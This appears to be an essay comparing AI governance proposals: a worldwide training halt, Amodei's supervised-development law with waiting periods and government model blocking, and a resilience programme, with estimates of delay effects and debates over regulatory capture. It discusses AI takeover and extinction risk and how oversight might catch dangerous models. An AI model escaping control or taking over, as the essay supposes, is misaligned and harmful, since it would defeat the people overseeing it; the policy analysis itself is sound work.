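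Side benefits can justify a policy only if they outweigh its drawbacks. The ability to switch off agents that are flooding the internet might be worth having for its own sake, but a decades-long ban on training better AI would sacrifice a great deal to get it. Scher and colleagues are right that people who don't worry about misalignment may still support a halt, but many of them could get most of what they want from a less restrictive policy.

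### A worldwide halt

The draft treaty would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training with more than 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would help find existing chips.

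Such a treaty works only if inspectors can catch cheating. They have a good chance with chips, because few companies make them and frontier training takes thousands. But better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, roughly the rate that made Cotra's forecast too slow, then after three years a training run at the legal limit would match one 27 times larger today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban the relevant research as well, and to enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a small research team is much easier to hide than a data centre. So the fast progress that makes a halt more attractive, by raising the risk, also makes it harder to enforce.

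The halt also needs almost everyone to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let others continue, they might gain a couple of years. The draft proposes that the two countries lead a coalition and pressure everyone else, but it acknowledges that the political will does not exist yet. It also lists drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead, some risk of authoritarian abuse, and losses for industry and investors.

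MIRI's leaders think extinction is very likely without drastic action, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 units, and a halt would remove half the risk but cause a loss of 20 units. The halt would prevent an expected loss of 45 units if the risk is 90%, and 5 units if it is 10%. On these figures, a halt is worthwhile only if the risk is above 40%, so MIRI's estimate easily justifies it but a 10% risk does not. Counting extinction as a loss far above 100 units would justify a halt even at 10%, but the argument then depends mostly on that value judgment. It may be a good argument for a halt, but a correct forecast of AI progress can't support it.

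### Amodei's plan

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a US law that would allow development to continue under supervision. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend that wait. The government could also block a dangerous model.

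Supporting this plan requires less pessimism about alignment than supporting a halt, but more confidence in the people carrying it out. Evaluators have to recognise dangerous models, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods show how hard that can be. Companies also have to use the extra time well.

The plan also depends on what rivals do. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They thought competition put every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A law would solve this problem among American companies, but not between the United States and China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese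 ones. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. He opposes a halt partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they fall well short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, its researcher Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, he would resume as slowly as the United States could. Lifland and Amodei both expect fast progress but disagree about how long alignment will take and whether China would agree to a deal.

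### How much time the delays buy

Anthropic has already delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effects separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

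| Measure | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later, for waits of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for waits of 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, since both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. But the explanation for the modest effect is convincing. While a company waits to use its newest model, its researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped in September to gain "an extra year or two". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström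 (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and a 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver ought to stop.

These estimates are about whether a measure works. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both accept the figure of two or three days, and neither would have a reason to change their estimate of the risk if that figure turned out to be wrong.

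The number of days also doesn't measure everything the six-week delay was for. Amodei said its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and to protect the files containing it from theft. If the delay stopped a theft, it could reduce the risk without postponing anything. Lifland's estimate is therefore only a weak reason to think the delay was useless, though it is a strong reason not to call it a slowdown.

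The value of a real slowdown depends on what people learn during it. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. A pause stops the steps, but the existing models remain dangerous while it lasts. If H is the total hazard added up over time, the probability of catastrophe is

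P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard, H, of about 1.39. Suppose a company pauses for a year while its existing models pose a hazard of 0.01 a month. If it learns nothing during the pause, H increases by 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe rises to 78%. If the year's research halves all the later hazard, the probability falls to 56%.

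Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so Gan works out how productive it would have to be. In his scenario, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times a proposed limit, so research would have to halve the risk almost six times. At the productivity he assumes, this would take at least 17.2 months even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety. The company has at most 30 months because of a rival's progress. It therefore cannot meet both the risk limit and the deadline if safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2 / 30) as productive as he assumes.

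The scenario also includes a way to use the time with fairly little loss to customers. A company would first put all its computing power into safety, then repeat the development it had postponed. Its computing power would have quadrupled after a year, so that development would need only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving more for safety. If safety research were just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they are more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting what would happen. Fast growth in capabilities is not evidence that safety research is this productive.

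### Resilience

Kapoor and colleagues' programme doesn't require rivals to comply, because it assumes that highly capable models will remain widely available. They grant that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they object to protecting existing institutions from change as an end in itself. Their proposals will work only if hospitals, courts and governments adapt quickly enough and people can survive and repair the harms. If MIRI is right that superintelligence would cause human extinction, the second condition fails.

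A city benefits from being able to run its water supply when its software fails, whether the cause is a hostile AI, a criminal or a bad update. In *Load-Bearing*, a report on American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. MIRI thinks governments could act now to keep critical infrastructure from depending on AI, mainly because dependence would make it harder to shut AI down. People with very different views of AI takeover could therefore support some of the same measures.

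| | How dangerous AI must be | What has to work | What rivals must do | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Dangerous enough to justify losing years of progress | Tracking chips and detecting banned research | Nearly all must stop | Lost benefits and intrusive inspections |
| Amodei's plan | Seriously dangerous, but manageable with care | Evaluation, and good use of extra time | US companies must obey, and China must stay behind or cooperate | Slower progress and compliance costs |
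| Resilience | Dangerous in ways that society can survive | Institutional reform | Nothing | Money and disruption |

Fast growth strengthens the case for all three policies by making powerful AI more likely or bringing it closer, but it does little to help anyone choose among them. Anyone who accepts the resilience programme because it requires the least from rivals should still check whether its reforms would work, since the programme is proposed partly because institutions adapt slowly.

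### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shut out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that small companies with many custom models cannot. If an assessment cost $10 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion could easily pay for it, but a start-up with revenue of $5 million could not.

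VandeHei and Allen report the reply of AI safety advocates, who have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and modify them. This point about risk is reasonable, but it strengthens Sacks's objection because it suggests that the rules should cover small companies. A better reply is that Amodei's proposals are for frontier models. A law with a high enough threshold would exempt most start-ups, but it wouldn't address the small models that worry safety advocates.

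Amodei also rejects some of the protection that a company seeking regulatory capture would probably want. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. This counts against the charge that he is seeking capture, although his company could still benefit from rules it already largely follows.

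*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval system, to discipline AI companies. Amodei wants both. Liability works best when someone is left to sue and the company can afford to pay, so it suits a faulty medical chatbot much better than an AI takeover. Sacks may not find this persuasive, because he also doubts the danger. In September he told CBS News that the fears were becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). That doubt is separate from his objection that the plan is a gift to large companies, since whether the plan favors them over small ones does not depend on how dangerous AI is.

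In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei's self-interest for the opposite reason. He shares the worry about a commercial race but thinks the industry can't restrain itself, and he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Amodei had compared independent evaluators to bank examiners, but Karpf replies that bank examiners work only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly meets this objection by giving the government power to block models, but Anthropic's measures remain voluntary until Congress passes a law.

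Self-interest is a good reason to examine a proposal closely, but it doesn't show that the proposal is bad. In the earlier calculation, the policy that removes a fifth of the risk is worth 2.0 and costs 1. If it also reduced competition, the observer should add that harm to the cost. The policy would still be worthwhile unless the added harm exceeded 1 unit.

### The charge that the warnings sped up the race

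Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that human-level AI was near wanted to slow its development but accelerated it. In his view, their warnings gave AI companies free publicity, helped make them rich and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation. henryaj argues that members of the movement also helped invent the technology, a charge that doesn't depend on publicity.

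Marcus's essay argued that the forecasts of rapid progress were far too bold, and that argument has held up poorly. But the charge that such warnings help attract investors doesn't require the forecasts to be wrong. An accurate warning that a technology will be enormously powerful may attract investors even better than an exaggerated one.

One reply is that the race would have happened anyway. Language models turned out to be useful and profitable, so companies had a reason to build them whether or not anyone had warned about takeover. This reply is plausible but hard to test, because nobody has a good estimate of how much later the race would have started without the warnings.

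Amodei instead admits that a safety-minded company's lead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks such a company can improve its rivals' behaviour. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even its own safety standards are far too low. Amodei's story is some evidence that good practices spread, but it doesn't show whether they reduce the danger by more than the faster race increases it.

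If the forecasters helped to bring about what they predicted, they deserve slightly less credit for foresight, but that doesn't make their policies wrong. People who helped to start an AI race may still know how to slow it, and governments choosing a policy now can't undo past investment.

The charge matters more for predicting how governments will react. A worldwide halt depends on leaders deciding to stop building AI when they hear that it could become uncontrollable. Marcus describes the opposite reaction from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who moved to a more compliant supplier after Amodei refused to let Anthropic's AI be used for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Marcus thinks hype about AI's power may have been part of the reason. One official's behaviour is weak evidence of what a government would do if it believed its survival was at stake. But anyone proposing a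 treaty needs some reason to expect the warnings to make governments more cautious, rather than just more eager to have the technology first.
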